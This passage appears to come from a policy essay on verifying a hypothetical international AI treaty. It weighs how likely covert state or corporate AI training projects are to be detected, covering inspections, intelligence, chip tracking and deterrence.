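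By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can verify AI work without exposing secrets. One team member estimates about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would be invented under Plan A. The team is less sure about detection without the new technology, but still thinks a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered. Larsen, who reported that the team disagreed about covert projects, thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis.

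The 10% estimate also depends on the deal surviving. The comment it comes from gives about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by the time a covert project succeeded. A state might therefore have a better chance of escaping the limits by waiting for the deal to fail than by building a secret data center.

Other estimates are similarly informal. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought espionage had a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it highly unlikely that a training run spread over many sites could stay hidden from a combination of detection methods, partly because inspecting one site may reveal its links to the others. This is a fair argument against dispersal, but it assumes inspectors can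 get into the first site.

Under Plan A, each country puts its data centers where the other can destroy them, and the chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the other side. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this deterrent needs quick and reliable detection. The "dry tinder" is the large stock of chips and software that a government could switch to forbidden research if the deal broke down. The paper warns that taking several days to detect a violation could then be too slow. Combining weak clues usually takes much longer.

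*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a later critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the warning would be unclear. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other has them. A warning about AI would depend on experts who notoriously disagree. Governments that accepted the same evidence could still disagree if they began with different levels of suspicion. After the five independent clues from the earlier example, a government that began with a 10% suspicion would reach 96%, but an ally that began at 1% would reach only 71%. The first might want to attack the site while the second wanted another inspection.

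Another commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thought that Plan A prepared for the wrong kind of cheating. The commenter argued that states rarely break a treaty openly and are more likely to cheat in small, deniable ways for years. The plan sets a numerical target for accounting for chips, but has no comparable figures for how often people could trick AI systems into helping with forbidden research or how much they could hide in monitored messages. Small violations would produce weak clues, each with an innocent explanation, and a government might never decide that the clues added up to a breach.

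### Who hides and who searches

The chance of exposure also depends on who is hiding the program and what access the searchers have. The table gives rough judgments for a project that needs tens of thousands of chips.

| Who hides the project | If inspectors have access | If other states have only their own intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A superpower | Fair chance of exposure, since it could hold back chips from the start | Poor to fair, and its purpose may stay unclear |
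| A smaller state | Good, because foreign suppliers' records provide a check on its chips | Fair to good |
| A company acting without its government's help | Very good, because its own government can search it and question its staff | Fair to good |

Covert AI development would be hardest to expose in a superpower, which has advantages at almost every stage. A superpower may already own millions of chips, and China can make its own. It also has many classified sites that it could lawfully refuse to open, a large pool of specialists and strong counterintelligence. The National Academies similarly estimated that Russia and the United States could hide the most plutonium.

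The record of nuclear inspections is little help in judging whether a superpower could hide AI development, because Iraq, Iran and Syria were much weaker than the countries looking for their programs. The Soviet biological weapons program, which stayed hidden for about sixteen years, is a closer precedent. Frontier AI needs much larger buildings, so it might be harder to hide, but other states could still have trouble proving what the buildings were for.

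A smaller state has to import its chips, and probably some of its experts, so it leaves records in countries it does not control. Other governments can also put more pressure on it to accept inspections. A company is even easier to investigate if its own government wants to enforce the treaty. If the government helps the company hide, investigators are effectively dealing with a state program.

A treaty would give searchers more access, but governments can improve their own intelligence without one. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations for managing the risks of AI that automates AI research. It recommended that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy unilateral ways of monitoring AI compute. It also recommended improving intelligence on foreign AI development, tracking American chip sales, and building a data center to demonstrate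 verification technology. IFP chose measures that it thinks would be useful even if the feared risks never appear.

Unilateral monitoring needs no foreign government's consent, so it could begin years before a treaty and continue if one collapsed. It would reveal little about what a known data center was computing. But monitoring ordinary data centers now would help analysts measure how often lawful sites show signs such as unexplained purchases or missing specialists. They could then replace some of the invented rates in calculations like these with measured ones.
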